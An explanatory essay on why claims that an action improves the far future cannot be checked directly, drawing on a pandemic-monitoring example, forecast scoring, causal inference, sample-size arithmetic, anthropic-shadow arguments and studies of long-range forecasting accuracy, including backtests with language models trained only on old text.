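# Why claims that an action improves the long-run future cannot be directly checked

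## What would a direct check require, and what is missing?

A long-run claim says that an action will make the world better, decades or centuries from now, than it would otherwise have been. Governments rely on such claims when they bury nuclear waste or decide how fast to cut carbon emissions, and philanthropic foundations do when they fund work against rare catastrophes. Longtermists, who think that what people ought to do now depends mostly on effects on the far future, rely on them almost entirely. AI systems will also produce them on request. In all these cases, the result that would show whether the claim was right comes long after people have had to act, if it comes at all.

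Suppose an adviser tells a health ministry that a pathogen-monitoring programme, such as routine genetic sequencing of sewage and hospital samples, will lower the chance of a civilisation-ending pandemic this century from 1.0% to 0.9%. Both figures are illustrative. A direct check would compare this claim with the outcome it is about, so that outcome needs to be defined precisely.

### A claim about a difference

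The adviser has not predicted that a pandemic will come, or that it won't. The adviser is comparing two versions of the century, one with the programme and one without, and rating the version with the programme higher. Write $V_t$ for how good the world is in year $t$, and $T$ for the last year that anyone is counting. The claim is then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\left[V_t(\text{with the programme}) - V_t(\text{without it})\right] > 0.$$

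The programme's value depends on its total effect over the years, so stopping an outbreak in 2040 adds little if a worse one gets through in 2045. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* lists what has to hold for most actions of this type to succeed: the state of the world they aim at must be better than the alternative, they must make that state more likely, that state must last once it exists, and the alternative would have had to last too. A monitoring programme could catch a dangerous outbreak and still fail because the safety it provided did not last.

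"Makes the world better" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to an action's average effect across possible outcomes or to its effect on what actually happens. Imagine a thousand copies of the century that start out identical and differ only in their accidents, such as which virus jumps from which animal or which laboratory worker gets careless. Suppose the adviser is exactly right and the programme can only help. Then 990 copies come through with or without it, 9 collapse with or without it, and 1 survives because of it. If survival counts as 1 and collapse as 0, the programme adds 0.001 on average, and people call an action good in expectation when this average effect is positive. Whether the action turned out well depends on the one copy that people actually live in, and in 999 of the copies the programme made no difference to survival.

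In Tarsney's version of longtermism, what a person ought to do depends on the expected results of her action, given the probabilities her evidence supports, and not on its actual results. That seems the right standard for advisers, who should not be blamed for bad luck. But it makes their advice harder to check, because a century without a collapse would most likely have followed a useless programme too, and a collapse would not show that a good programme was a bad bet.

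### Checks that work

Weather forecasters face the easiest version of this problem. In 1950, the US Weather Bureau was trying out forecasts that gave a probability of rain for the next six hours, and *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed a way to grade them. The modern form of the Brier score, given in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), is the mean of $(o_i - p_i)^2$, where $p_i$ is the stated probability and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, and one who gives every event 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster can expect her best average score by stating the probability she really believes.

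Brier's worked example had ten forecasts, and it rained in three of the ten periods. His forecaster scored 0.095 on the modern scale (Brier's own scale ran twice as high). Someone who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.21. The comparison is essential because a low score may only mean that the events were easy to predict. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a test of language models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, makes the same point and compares each model with the base rate, which is how often such events happen.

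A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Brier's colleagues were poorly calibrated. Over a run of 85 forecasts, it rained on only half of the occasions when they had put the chance at 80% or more. With a table of such results, they could lower their figures and try again within weeks. But calibration alone is easy to achieve. Someone who gives the long-run average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) gives the standard decomposition of the Brier score, in which one term measures calibration and another measures how well the forecaster separates the occasions when the event happens from the rest.

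Medical trials test what an action does, which is harder than testing a prediction of what will happen. Starting in late July 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech randomly assigned about 43,000 people to receive either their Covid-19 vaccine or a placebo. About 18,000 people in each group had no sign of earlier infection. Within a few months, 8 of these people in the vaccine group had fallen ill with Covid-19, compared with 162 in the placebo group.

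Some trials take much longer. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, describe one that began in 2004 and compared ten-year survival after two kinds of heart bypass operation. The investigators expected 25% of patients to die after one and 20% after the other, and calculated that they needed 1,464 patients in each group. They enrolled 3,102 in total. However, 16.4% of the patients due to have the more elaborate operation did not get it, and the investigators lost track of others. Despite these problems, the trial was still a direct check, though its ten-year horizon made it slower and more expensive than a check at six hours.

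### The answer comes too late to correct anyone

Outcome feedback is information about how an action turned out, received in time to correct later choices. Brier's colleagues received it every six hours, but the adviser will receive none. By 2100 the adviser will be dead, the ministry will have renewed or scrapped the programme many times, and even a perfect verdict would reach nobody who relied on the advice. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a standing obstacle to forecasting tournaments, because organisers cannot reward accuracy on questions with answers decades away. The ministry cannot use earlier advisers' track records either, since Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts that look more than a century ahead.

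The essay *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* raises this as an objection. It calls the case for strong longtermism "unfalsifiable" and complains that there is no good feedback mechanism for judging the interventions strong longtermism recommends. It contrasts a grant to legal scholars drafting a model treaty on space settlement with one for malaria prevention in Nigeria, where evidence about the effect already exists. The complaint about feedback seems correct. But "unfalsifiable" is too strong, at least for the adviser's claim, which is definitely true or false and has parts that people can test this year, such as whether the sequencing works and how many days the programme takes to spot a new virus. Nobody can test this year whether fast detection would take 0.1 percentage points off the century's risk.

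Machine-learning systems, like meteorologists, need feedback. They get it from a training signal, a score or label that determines which outputs the system learns to produce more often. Outcomes can supply that signal if they arrive quickly enough. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes training a language model on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events between July 2024 and January 2026, with rewards based on how its probabilities compared with what happened. On 965 held-out questions, the version trained on the Brier score, where lower is better, achieved 0.165. Giving the base rate every time would have scored about 0.204, so the model had learned more than the base rate. But all of these questions had known answers before training started, and no one can assemble thousands of outcomes that each take a century to observe.

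When outcomes are missing, developers can train a system on the assessments of a judge, which may be a person or another model. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Typically, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developers use those predictions as the reward. Suppose a system drafts two memos for the ministry. One puts the programme's benefit at 0.1 percentage points with a crisp argument, and the other describes the effect as too small to estimate. If raters prefer the first memo, training pushes the system towards memos like it, regardless of what the world is actually like in 2100.

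### Only one history happens

Suppose someone could wait until 2100 and see that the ministry had run the programme and the world had survived. To check the claim, she would also need to know what would have happened if the ministry had not acted. She could not observe this counterfactual because it never happened.

This problem arises over any time horizon. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, the statistician Holland (1986) defined the effect of a treatment on a single case as the difference between two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without it. He called the impossibility of observing both outcomes on the same case the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". For example, if a fourth-grader spends the year on a new arithmetic course, we can observe her test score at the end of the year, but never the score she would have had after taking the standard course instead.

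People still draw causal conclusions, and Holland described two ways they do it. One is to assume that a case stays the same over time. Someone who flicks a light switch concludes that the flick lit the room, because the room was dark a moment earlier and would presumably have stayed dark. That conclusion would be much weaker if the light had been flickering on and off by itself all evening. The other way is to average over many cases. Nobody knows what the vaccine did for any one participant in the Pfizer trial, but the 18,000 people on placebo show well enough what would have happened to 18,000 similar people without the vaccine.

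The adviser can use neither route. Comparing this century with the last one would mean assuming that the two are alike apart from the programme, but they differ in air travel, the size of cities and what a biology laboratory can make. Averaging would require many worlds, and there is only one. A government could split that world into smaller pieces by picking cities at random for monitoring and measuring how quickly each city detects an outbreak. This could show whether monitoring speeds up detection, but not whether it prevents collapse. A pandemic bad enough to end civilisation would spread from unmonitored cities to monitored ones, and an early warning in a monitored city would protect the others too, so both groups would have the same outcome.

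Asking forecasters for the missing half is difficult because their answers may reflect more than the policy's effect. Karger and colleagues give the example of asking how many Americans will die of Covid-19 if the government mandates masks, and how many if it does not. A forecaster may believe firmly that masks save lives and still give the higher number for the mandate, because governments are most likely to impose mandates when a pandemic is going badly. Karger and colleagues propose having forecasters assume that the policy starts immediately, with everything else as it is. In one of their examples, which is close to the ministry's case, forecasters are asked how much doubling US funding for the World Health Organization would change the chance that a pandemic kills more than a million people in 2023. The difference between the forecasts with and without the policy is an estimate of its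 effect, but that estimate is still a forecast, and there is nothing to compare it to.

### One century is too small a sample

Even if a minister could wait a century for the result, it would probably provide little evidence. The minister initially gives equal odds to the adviser being right and to the programme doing nothing. The century then passes without a collapse, which had a 99.1% chance of happening if the adviser was right and a 99.0% chance if the programme did nothing. Bayes' rule therefore raises the minister's probability that the adviser is right from 50% to about 50.03%.

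The Brier score does no better. After a safe century, the adviser's forecast of 0.9% scores 0.000081 and a rival's 1.0% scores 0.0001. A third forecaster who said zero gets a perfect score of 0, and would do so in about 99 centuries out of 100.

How many centuries would be enough? Statisticians who plan trials settle two error rates in advance. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of announcing an effect when there is none. Power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting an effect of the expected size when it is really there. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the number of cases needed in each group to tell two proportions apart:

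$$n=\frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two risks, and the $z$ values come from the normal distribution: 1.960 for a 5% significance level and 0.842 for 80% power. With the adviser's illustrative risks of 0.010 and 0.009,

$$n=\frac{(1.960+0.842)^2\,(0.0099+0.008919)}{(0.001)^2}\approx 148{,}000.$$

So the check needs about 148,000 comparable worlds with the programme and another 148,000 without it, all observed for a century. Around 1,480 of the worlds without the programme would collapse, compared with around 1,330 of those with it. Chance alone would typically shift the gap between those counts by about 53 in either direction, so a gap of 148 is only just large enough to rely on.

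The placebo group in the vaccine trial had a risk of about 0.9%, close to the adviser's 1.0%. By the same formula, the trial would have needed very roughly 1,000 people in each group, though Gan warns that the approximation is poor when fewer than five cases are expected in a group. The number is this small because the vaccine removed 95% of the risk, whereas the programme would remove only 10%. Hickey and colleagues point out that the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, so halving the effect quadruples the sample. If the programme only reduced the risk to 0.95%, each group would need about 606,000 worlds.

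Even if the adviser promised to halve the risk, from 1.0% to 0.5%, the formula would still give about 4,700 worlds in each group. A medical trial with 148,000 patients in each group would be enormously expensive, but it could in principle be done with enough money and time. The examples from the rain forecast to the bypass trial were progressively harder to check, but a trial on worlds is impossible because we have only one.

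### The worst outcome may leave nobody to record it

In the pandemic example, if civilisation ends, probably nobody will be left to check the forecasts. A forecaster who put the risk at zero will therefore look right to everyone who can check. A claim about flood defences would not have this problem.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that the historical record understates the frequency of catastrophes that leave no observers. Their simplified example is a supervolcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given stretch of human evolution and that humans have a 10% chance of surviving. In a thousand such histories, 500 have an eruption, and humans survive in 50 of those. Humans are therefore around to look back in 550 histories, and only 50 of these, or 9%, include an eruption. The true chance of 50% is 5.5 times as high. For an event that nobody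 survives, this ratio has no upper limit, and they concluded that people should have no confidence in estimates based on history alone.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disagrees. Besides the geological record, survivors know that they are still here after many generations. This is much more likely if deadly eruptions are rare, so it is evidence that they are. Thomas accepts that, given survival, the true rate is probably higher than the observed one, but he argues that the fact of survival lowers the estimate by the same amount, so the observed frequency is a fair guide overall. Similarly, someone who has seen a coin land tails a thousand times should conclude that heads is rare for that coin.

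Thomas seems to have the stronger argument for natural hazards with a long geological record, but this is of little help to the adviser. A pathogen built in a laboratory has no such record, and Thomas himself says there is little evidence to draw on for new kinds of catastrophe. His argument also concerns how to estimate a risk from a long run of past survival. Even if he is right, no one would be left to observe the event that would count most heavily against a forecaster who put the risk at zero.

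### Better by whose standard?

Even if someone could observe all 296,000 worlds, they would have only two counts of collapses. The adviser's claim was about $V$, how good the world is, and getting from the counts to $V$ requires weights that no observation supplies. Those weights must reflect how bad the loss of privacy from a century of sampling everyone's sewage would be, and whether a collapse's losses include the people who would have been born in 2300 or only the people who died. Tarsney's own calculations add up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, and he acknowledges that the results are sensitive to that choice. On a view that gives weight only to people alive today, most of the adviser's sum would be excluded.

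The standards for what counts as an improvement also change while the programme runs. Nineteenth-century engineers considered draining a marsh an improvement, and many governments now pay to restore marshes. A judge in 2100 could apply the values of the ministry that paid for the programme, which she may find mistaken, or she could apply her own. Her own values are not neutral either, because if the century had gone differently, different people with different opinions would be judging it. The vaccine trial did not have this problem, since hardly anyone thinks catching Covid-19 is good.

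### What people can test instead

The ministry still has to decide, so people in its position use proxy checks, which test something observable now that they think is associated with the claim being true. Officials could look up how accurate long-range forecasts from past decades were, to judge whether advisers of this sort have earned any trust. They could pay reviewers to go through the adviser's argument step by step, as developers do when they have judges grade a model's reasoning. They could also use an early measurement, such as the number of days the programme takes to spot a new pathogen, in place of the distant result. Statisticians call such a measurement a surrogate.

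Some errors can be found without waiting. An adviser who puts the chance of a civilisation-ending pandemic at 0.9% by 2100 and at 1.2% by 2070 has broken the rules of probability, since every pandemic before 2070 is also a pandemic before 2100. Philosophers call probabilities that obey these rules coherent, and testing for coherence takes an afternoon. The ministry could also put its question to separate teams of superforecasters, people whose short-range forecasts have been measured as unusually accurate, and reward them for coming close to the other team's median answer. Karger and colleagues tried this during the Covid-19 pandemic, asking how 13 US government policies affected deaths in 2020 and 2021.

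## What do long-range forecasts that have come due show?

If forecasts made in 1975 for 2000 were usually right, the health ministry has some reason to listen to an adviser who forecasts 75 years ahead. If they were no better than guesses, the ministry should discount the advice heavily, however well written it is.

### Why most old forecasts teach little

In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser studied the track record of long-range forecasts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how far it could rely on its own forecasts of ten years or more. He found very little evidence, because hardly any of the many old forecasts are in a form that a later reader can grade.

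Long-range forecasts are often worded too vaguely to be marked right or wrong. In 1964, forecasters predicted that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast has to be. In the same year they predicted a central data store with "wide access" by 1991, which came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands of users or billions. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 was precise enough to check, and it was wrong, since the figure was about 370. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check, though. A 1967 forecast was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000. The researchers Muehlhauser commissioned to check such forecasts found two population sources that disagreed substantially, one of which started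 counting at age 15.

Very few of the old forecasters gave probabilities, and words like "likely" don't show exactly how sure they were. A person who is right half the time has done badly if she was 90% sure of each forecast, but rather well if she was 50% sure. The old exercises also seldom recorded what a naive method, such as extending the current trend, would have predicted. Most of the forecasters also had little reason to try hard. Muehlhauser could find no sign that the organisers or funders of even the most prominent long-range studies ever checked whether the forecasts were right.

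People arguing about long-range forecasting therefore tend to rely on anecdotes, citing either prescient predictions or embarrassing ones.

### Technology forecasts, and how much depends on the marking

Technology forecasts are a partial exception, because people can usually find out whether a device exists. Kott and Perconti (2018) reviewed the few earlier studies and added one of their own in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. The figures they report seem inconsistent at first.

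A 2013 study by Fye and coworkers examined forecasts of the year in which a technology would arrive. It counted a forecast as a success if the technology arrived early or late by no more than 30% of the forecast's horizon. About 38% of forecasts made up to ten years ahead succeeded, against 14% of those made 11 or more years ahead. The long forecasts did much worse even though the rule gave them more leeway. A technology due in 5 years had to arrive within 18 months of the stated date, while one due in 20 years could be 6 years early or late. The study excluded forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, so the 14% figure covers only forecasts of 11 to 20 years, far short of a century.

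Kott and Perconti, both of the US Army Research Laboratory, found 76% accuracy in 81 statements about the military technology of 2020. They took the statements from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel, and had ten senior Army scientists judge them, with partial credit for near misses. A statement counted as true if, by 2020 at the latest, any technologically developed country had built and tested such a system, offered it for sale, or used it, even experimentally. A technology that appeared fifteen years early therefore got full credit, though it would have failed under Fye's rule. Kott and Perconti also excluded statements too vague to assess. They were stricter in one respect, because they deleted the forecasters' caveats and turned "possible, if research goes well" into a flat prediction.

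Most of the gap between 14% and 76% probably comes from how the forecasts were marked, and neither number is likely to help the ministry much. The meaning of a score also depends on how well guessing would have done. Kott and Perconti cite a study in which forecasters in 1981 sorted 18 developments in mental health care into nine that would happen within 30 years and nine that would not. They got 13 right, or 72%. Someone tossing a coin for each one would get 13 or more right about one time in twenty.

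Comparisons within each study are more useful, because the marking was the same throughout. In Kott and Perconti's sample, forecasts about sensing, communication and computing averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65. Albright (2002) checked forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 and found a similar split, with about 80% correct for computers and communications and under 50% for everything else. Albright argued that computing power was already growing steadily and getting cheaper in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend. If that is right, the ministry should ask whether its adviser has such a trend. The cost of sequencing DNA might be one, but the yearly chance that somebody releases an engineered virus is not, because nobody has a series of past values for it.

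Kott and Perconti admit a larger gap in their method. They scored only the technologies that forecasters had mentioned, so failing to predict a technology that later arrived did not lower the forecasters' scores. Such a failure would matter for advice on pandemics, because the most dangerous laboratory technique of 2070 may be one that no one has thought of yet.

### A 25-year test with probabilities attached

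The best evidence so far comes from questions that the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked in 1988 and 1997 and could not finish scoring until 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) avoided most of the faults on Muehlhauser's list, because the questions were precise, the forecasters gave probabilities, and the researchers could compare the forecasts with those of simple rules.

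Tetlock's study had 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a state's borders would change, either through secession or through force or negotiation between states. Tetlock chose subjects that change slowly but do change. A question that was impossible to answer in 1997, such as who would be the American president in 2022, would not have separated good forecasters from bad ones, and neither would an easy one, such as whether Iceland would build a bomb.

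Within 25 years, 5 of the 42 nuclear questions (21 from each year) and 9 of the 40 border questions had come out as yes. The Brier scores below pool all three horizons.

| | Nuclear proliferation | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Changes within 25 years | 5 of 42 | 9 of 40 |
| Specialists' Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Non-specialists' Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Score from giving the overall frequency every time | about 0.077 | 0.128 |
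| Rise in score per extra year of horizon | 0.002 | 0.005 |

On proliferation, the specialists clearly did better than the educated non-specialists, and not simply because they predicted it more often. When they put a chance above 50%, specialists were wrong 15 times out of 66 and non-specialists 37 times out of 83. On borders, having written about secession or boundary disputes did not help, and the small difference in the table is well within what chance would produce. Both groups still did better than they would have by forecasting the overall frequency, which they had no way of knowing at the time.

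Errors grew 2.5 times faster on borders than on proliferation. By 25 years, the score on borders had reached about 0.15, while forecasting the 25-year frequency for every case would have scored about 0.17. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that accuracy declines faster on topics where expertise doesn't help even at short range, but they are comparing only two topics. If the pattern holds more generally, the ministry could test its advisers on five-year questions and draw conclusions about 25-year ones.

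Tetlock and colleagues say plainly that the study is weak. Only four of the 13 people in 1988 counted as specialists. Participants covered about one country a minute. They answered on a scale with steps of 10 percentage points and were told to enter zero for any probability closer to zero than to 10%. Zero made up 65% of all answers. The ministry's adviser would have entered zero for the century both with and without the programme. Tetlock's team also excluded subjects that change in fewer than 5% of cases over 25 years, which would have ruled out a 1% risk of collapse.

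The proliferation result is also weak because it rests on few events. Three countries account for all five changes: India once, and Pakistan and North Korea twice each because both groups of forecasters had to consider them. India and Pakistan carried out their tests in the same month of 1998, Pakistan in response to India. The researchers' significance test compared 126 pairs of scores, one for each question at each horizon, but those scores depend on only two or three surprises. Correctly worrying about South Asia and North Korea was therefore most of what a specialist needed to score well.

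To check whether the specialists had just been lucky in how history went, Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts against alternative histories. When they assumed Iran had acquired nuclear weapons, the specialists' lead grew slightly. When they assumed a nuclear arms race across the Middle East, the lead shrank but remained. This is a sensible way to address the problem that only one history happens, although the researchers chose the alternatives themselves, already knowing what had happened.

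A single event can reverse the ranking of two groups of forecasters, as a question about nuclear war shows. In 1997, proliferation specialists gave an average chance of 11% that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within 25 years, and the other forecasters gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. But if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have had the worse Brier score, 0.85 against 0.73. The absence of nuclear use is only slight evidence that the specialists' forecasts are more reliable. The specialists gave that outcome an 89% chance and the others gave it 82%, so a reader who trusted both groups equally in 1997 should now favour the specialists by about 52 to 48. Knowing which group to trust would also reveal almost nothing about the risk up to 2097, because the two groups' forecasts for the full century were 40% and 42%.

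Long-range political forecasting appears to be possible for at least one topic over 25 years, contrary to what some sceptics had argued. Tetlock and colleagues claim no more than this from their study, and they describe their questions as easy ones from a calm period.

### Four months of argument about the end of the world

Tetlock's forecasters worked quickly and answered questions about matters far more ordinary than the end of civilisation. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, gave people more time and asked directly about such catastrophes. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts in fields such as artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons and disease. They answered up to 172 questions, explained their reasoning to one another, and could earn money by persuading others.

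The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert's final estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 6%, and the median superforecaster's was 1%. For a catastrophe short of extinction, the medians were 20% and 9%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that well-informed people on opposing sides barely changed each other's views, despite having four months to exchange arguments and a financial incentive to do it well. The researchers think this is puzzling if the participants were calmly weighing evidence about the distant future, but less so if people look for support for what they already believe when they are unlikely to be shown wrong. In support of the second explanation, they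 note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range.

In the discussion under the institute's announcement, participants offer more mundane explanations. One says replies to his comments often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the question. Another doubts that anyone changes their mind about something so complex in a comment thread. A reader also points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. These problems probably did reduce persuasion, but they don't explain why people who argued in the same format roughly agreed about the next few years and disagreed so sharply about 2100.

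The wording of a question can change people's answers about extinction more than arguments do. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An institute employee expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this.

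By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, and the institute scored the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters were less accurate than two simple rules, which were to assume that nothing will change or that the current trend will continue. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that it was more accurate than the no-change rule, and no evidence that it was more accurate than the trend rule.

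The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Average scores may therefore be a poor guide to choosing long-range advisers, since a forecast of zero risk has the same advantage. The tournament also included a case of fast change that both groups thought unlikely. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. But both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would take straight from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, while the actual amount was 0.01 million.

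The organisers had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range views deserved more trust. If the people who did best on the 38 questions had also given a low probability of extinction, for example, that would have been a reason to lean towards low estimates. But the correlations between short-range accuracy and beliefs about each long-run risk were all close to zero.

This result leaves open whether good short-range forecasters are also good long-range ones, because the institute correlated accuracy with beliefs about 2100, and accuracy about 2100 can't be measured yet. The result also isn't very surprising. If worried and unworried people expected similar things by 2025, their forecasts up to then would be about equally accurate, whichever group is right about the century. More of the questions come due in 2030, but they will help only to the extent that the two groups answered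 them differently.

### Forecasters who have never heard of the outcome

A 25-year forecasting test that starts now will finish around 2051. A backtest avoids the wait by asking a forecaster about past events whose outcomes the tester knows but the forecaster doesn't. No living person can take such a test about the twentieth century, because everyone already knows how it went. A language model could take one if it had learned nothing from after the date of the question.

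Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, note that prompting a modern model to behave as if its knowledge stopped earlier does not reliably remove what it learned later. Letting the model search old web pages can also reveal later information. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, restricted a search engine to pages from before a certain date and still got an article explaining the mechanics of the Electoral College, which was relevant to the query only because of the later attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

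They also found that the choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose a tester in 2026 asks whether a certain treaty will collapse before 2040. She can mark the question only if the treaty has already collapsed, because otherwise the answer isn't known yet. Including the question in a marked set therefore reveals that the answer is yes. Their remedy is to use only questions for which the tester could have confirmed any of the possible answers by now.

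Several groups have tried to solve the first problem by training models only on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words and fragments of words) of English published before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller one, TypewriterLM, trained on text that ends in 1913. In principle, someone could ask TypewriterLM about 2013 and check its hundred-year forecast today, which isn't possible with any group of people.

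So far, neither team has run that test. What they measured is how improbable the models found descriptions of events that really happened. A language model works by assigning probabilities to the next piece of text, so it also assigns a probability $P$ to any whole sentence. The measure, which researchers call surprisingness, is

$$\frac{-\log_2 P(\text{description})}{\text{length of the description in bytes}}$$

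A byte is roughly one letter. If the figure rises from 1.2 to 1.5 for a 100-letter description, the model has given that exact wording a probability about a billion times lower.

Levine and colleagues computed the surprisingness of nearly 5,000 entries from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". Surprisingness rose after talkie's cutoff, most noticeably for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues did the same with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the years 1700 to 2025. The models trained on old text assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's results were fairly flat over the whole period.

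These curves show that the models have less information about later decades, but they don't measure how well the models would forecast. A model trained on text up to 1930 would assign a low probability to a description of a satellite launch because of the vocabulary, even if its training text included plenty of optimism about space travel. Luo and colleagues have evidence from a different test that style alone affects performance. When they rewrote questions about everyday activities in the English of around 1800, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of GPT-2 XL, a model trained on web text, dropped from 48.2% to 41.2%. Both lists also contain only events that happened. Computing a Brier score would require asking for the probability of each event and including a fair number of events that never took place.

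Levine and colleagues call their measurement an early attempt and plan better ones. In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, on the Canadian history site Active History, a critic objects that they published too little for others to reproduce it. Other evidence comes from scattered conversations. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* quotes a talkie response that a second world war was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". This single response concerns one war and includes no probability.

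The builders of these models have not managed to exclude all later information. An earlier version of talkie could answer questions about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the released version contains some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced one way this happens. Libraries may date a journal by the year it first appeared, so a volume from the 1960s can pass a filter meant to stop at 1913. Information about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 got into TypewriterLM this way. When they quizzed several such models about events after their cutoffs, at most 0.9% of the answers showed real knowledge of the event. But the models also did poorly on events before their cutoffs. Under the stricter marking, which also required the correct year, the best version of TypewriterLM got 6.2% of these earlier events right, and talkie got 34.5%. A model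 that can recall little of its training text will also reveal little of what has leaked into it, so the low rate does not show that little leaked, and better models may reveal more.

The choice of events is a separate problem that better filtering would not fix. For their quiz, Luo and colleagues kept 1,744 questions that a modern Google model could answer, so the test leans towards events that are famous now. Wikipedia's timelines already lean the same way, because their editors know which assassination started a war. A forecaster in 1913 had to pick out the important developments herself, and a list compiled afterwards removes that task. A fair test would draw its questions from what people in 1913 were wondering about, including the things they feared or hoped for that never happened.

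Even then, a good score would measure only the model's skill. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared a range of models with English texts from 1831 to 1930 and found that none yet represents the period in a fully convincing way. So if talkie failed, that would not show that an informed person in 1930 would have failed too.

### Forecasting what an action will do

Even a perfect record of predicting events such as nuclear tests, border changes and medals for mathematics would not be enough for the ministry to check its adviser's claim that the programme will make a difference. In *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a funding proposal on the website Manifund, the economist David Bernard distinguishes "state" forecasts, which are predictions about how the world will be, from "impact" forecasts, which are predictions about the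 difference an action makes. He points out that almost all research on forecasting has dealt with state forecasts.

Someone can be good at predicting outcomes but bad at predicting the effects of an action, or the reverse. A forecaster might predict malaria deaths in Nigeria very well by extending the trend, yet have no idea how many of those deaths a new bed-net programme would prevent. Another forecaster might be far too pessimistic about a country's future but still be right that a policy would improve it by a tenth, because her pessimism affects her forecasts both with and without the policy.

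Bernard proposed testing impact forecasts on long randomised trials, where the control group provides an estimate of what would have happened without the intervention. He and Philipp Schoenegger collected 25,980 forecasts from 511 people, who predicted the short-run and long-run results of seven trials that had measured effects after at least five years. Experienced forecasters and academics both did better than lay people. In a progress report on Manifund, Bernard wrote that the forecasters had also beaten the academics, although he had recruited fewer academics than he wanted because the pay of $50 an hour was too low to interest many.

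These forecasts are closer to the ministry's problem than forecasts about borders or bombs. However, they provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they all concern the same seven trials, and a person who happened to understand two or three of those trials would score well. Other researchers have tried to predict long-run trial results statistically from early measurements, without asking people for their judgement.

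In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt analysed a much larger set of forecasts, 53,298 in all, for 100 social-science research projects posted on a prediction website between 2020 and 2024. Results were available for 66 of the projects. The average forecast was a good guide to which treatments would have larger effects, so people can foresee to some extent what an action will do. But forecasters overestimated the effects on average. Academics were slightly more accurate than non-academics, specialists in the relevant field were no more accurate than other people, and more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate.

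If the ministry's adviser resembles these forecasters, the ministry should suspect that the claimed cut of 0.1 percentage points is too large, even if the adviser sounds certain. It is harder to know how far to lower the figure. Researchers can measure the usual exaggeration for social-science projects because they can observe the results, but they have no such measurement for programmes meant to prevent something that has never happened.

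## Why must a training signal for long-run benefit rest on judgement?

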